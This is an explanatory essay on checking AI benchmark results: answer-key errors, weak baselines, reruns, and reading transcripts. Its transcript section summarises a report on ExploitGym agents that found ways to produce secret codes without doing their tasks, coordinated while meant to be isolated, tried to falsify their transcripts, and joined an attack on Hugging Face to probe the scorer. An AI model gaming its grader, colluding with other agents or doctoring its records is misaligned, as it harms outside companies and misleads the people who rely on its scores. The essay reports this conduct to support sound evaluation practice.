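Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, so some of the old scores were probably too low. The revision also reduced the hardest tier from 50 to 43 problems, so scores from before and after it aren't directly comparable.

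The errors explain very little of the progress on that tier, though. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Even if 42% of its problems had been impossible to get right, that model would have solved only about 8.6% of the sound ones (5/0.58), far below the 97.6% reported for Astra. After the SWE-bench audit, in contrast, much of the models' apparent remaining weakness turned out to be a fault in the test.

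### Rerunning the test

Rerunning an evaluation can show whether somebody else gets the same score. This is especially useful when a claim depends on a comparison between methods, because researchers have little reason to get the best performance out of the method they hope to beat.

In 2025, Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved the reasoning of language models. They couldn't find the improvements, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026). The papers' scores for the models before training were well below those others had already reported for the same models.

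Stoltz and colleagues suggest several ways a test can understate a model's ability before training, including the wording of the prompt, limits on length, and programs that fail to recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 64% of a mathematics test right, but the researchers' program can't read a fifth of its correct answers because they're in the wrong format. Its measured score is about 51%. If training teaches the model to use the right format and very little else, it might then score 65%. The researchers would report a gain of 14 points, but only one of those points would come from better mathematics.

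Weak baselines are also a problem outside language models. Stoltz and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 76 papers, all claiming that machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of those papers, the standard methods did worse than they should have. Before believing a claimed gain, a reader should look up the baseline's score in other sources, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require running anything.

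When an independent score differs from the developer's, there are three main explanations besides chance:

- Different settings. SecureBio's score for o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test was 15 points below OpenAI's, but SecureBio had used the harder answer format.
- A changed model. The version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard wasn't the one people could download.
- An error. OpenAI had to revise Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test.

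Testing a second model can help separate these explanations. In the virology case, the older o1 also did much worse under SecureBio's conditions, so o3's worse result can be explained without supposing that OpenAI changed the model between the two tests.

A careful rerun includes, as a control, a model whose score is well established. A model with downloadable weights is preferable because the developer can't change a copy the tester has downloaded. If the control gets its usual score but the model being tested doesn't match its published one, the tester's setup is probably sound. The tester then copies the developer's settings as closely as possible. If that closes the gap between the rerun and published scores, the settings caused it. If the gap remains and the developer still offers an older dated version of the model, running that version can show whether the model has changed. If neither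 step explains the gap, one side may have made an error, and comparing individual answers is the best way to find it.

Chance can also explain a small gap. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 questions and 77% in the rerun, a difference of six questions. If the model always gives the same answer to 160 of the questions but has an even chance of getting each of the other 40 right, two runs with the same setup will typically differ by four or five questions, so a gap of six would not be unusual.

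A developer may exaggerate a model's score, but an outsider may also get too low a score by using a poor prompt or too small a budget. The most common mistake is to assume that the lower score is more accurate. Before METR measures a model's time horizon, it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses suitable software to run it with, and fixes spurious failures. It then runs each of the main tasks six times. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a rerun that a blogger does in a weekend should carry less weight.

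A tester using a public interface also can't switch off the safeguards, run private questions or test a model that the developer has withdrawn. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models, partly because other people can repeat the work.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what a model did in a run, sometimes including its private reasoning. Transcripts can show how a model succeeded or failed, which a success rate can't. A dramatic example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

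OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, where each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. In a table of results, each run would be a success or a failure. METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and found several things that such a table would have hidden:

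- Some of the tasks were impossible, which the makers of ExploitGym hadn't intended. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these.
- Within hours of setting up a message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks.
- They mostly held back from simply submitting the codes because they believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so this would have worked.
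- Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task, in order to gather information for the others.
- The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The success rate could therefore have been too high or too low. An agent might have succeeded by simply generating the code, or failed because it lacked the skill, had an impossible task, or had put its own task at risk to help the group. An agent that gave up on an impossible task would also get the same score as one that spent days attacking another company.

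Transcripts can be altered or misread, however. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR also had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, and even the human investigators misunderstood some of the material. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and only learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

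OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. METR reports that, except where the report mentions it, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

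The most common mistake with transcripts is to calculate a rate from striking examples. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board, or 58%, joined the attack. METR analysed only agents that had used the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so 58% is not an estimate of the share of OpenAI's agents that would attack a company. If there were at least 20,000, at most 3.5% joined in. The agents also influenced each other, so the 700 didn't decide independently.

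A random sample of transcripts can support an estimate of a rate in the group it came from. METR randomly sampled 30 agents' records and found that 9 of the agents had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. The estimated rate is therefore 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%, and it applies only to agents in METR's collection.

### What no reanalysis can recover

Each of the five checks requires access to a table, a file of outcomes, a question, a working model or a transcript. If a developer never releases a test, outsiders can't audit its questions or run it on another model. Recalculating the score won't show whether the 33 questions about biological weapons are excellent or useless.

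Reanalysing or rerunning an evaluation also cannot reveal variants that a developer tried but never named. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 private variants because those had appeared on a public website. If Meta had compared them on its own computers, the published score would have looked the same, and Singh and colleagues could not have counted the variants.

Reanalysing published results can't reveal behaviour that nobody tested. An ExploitGym score measures whether an agent can break into a piece of software. It doesn't measure whether agents that are supposed to be isolated will find each other and organise, so no reanalysis of earlier scores could have predicted that they would.
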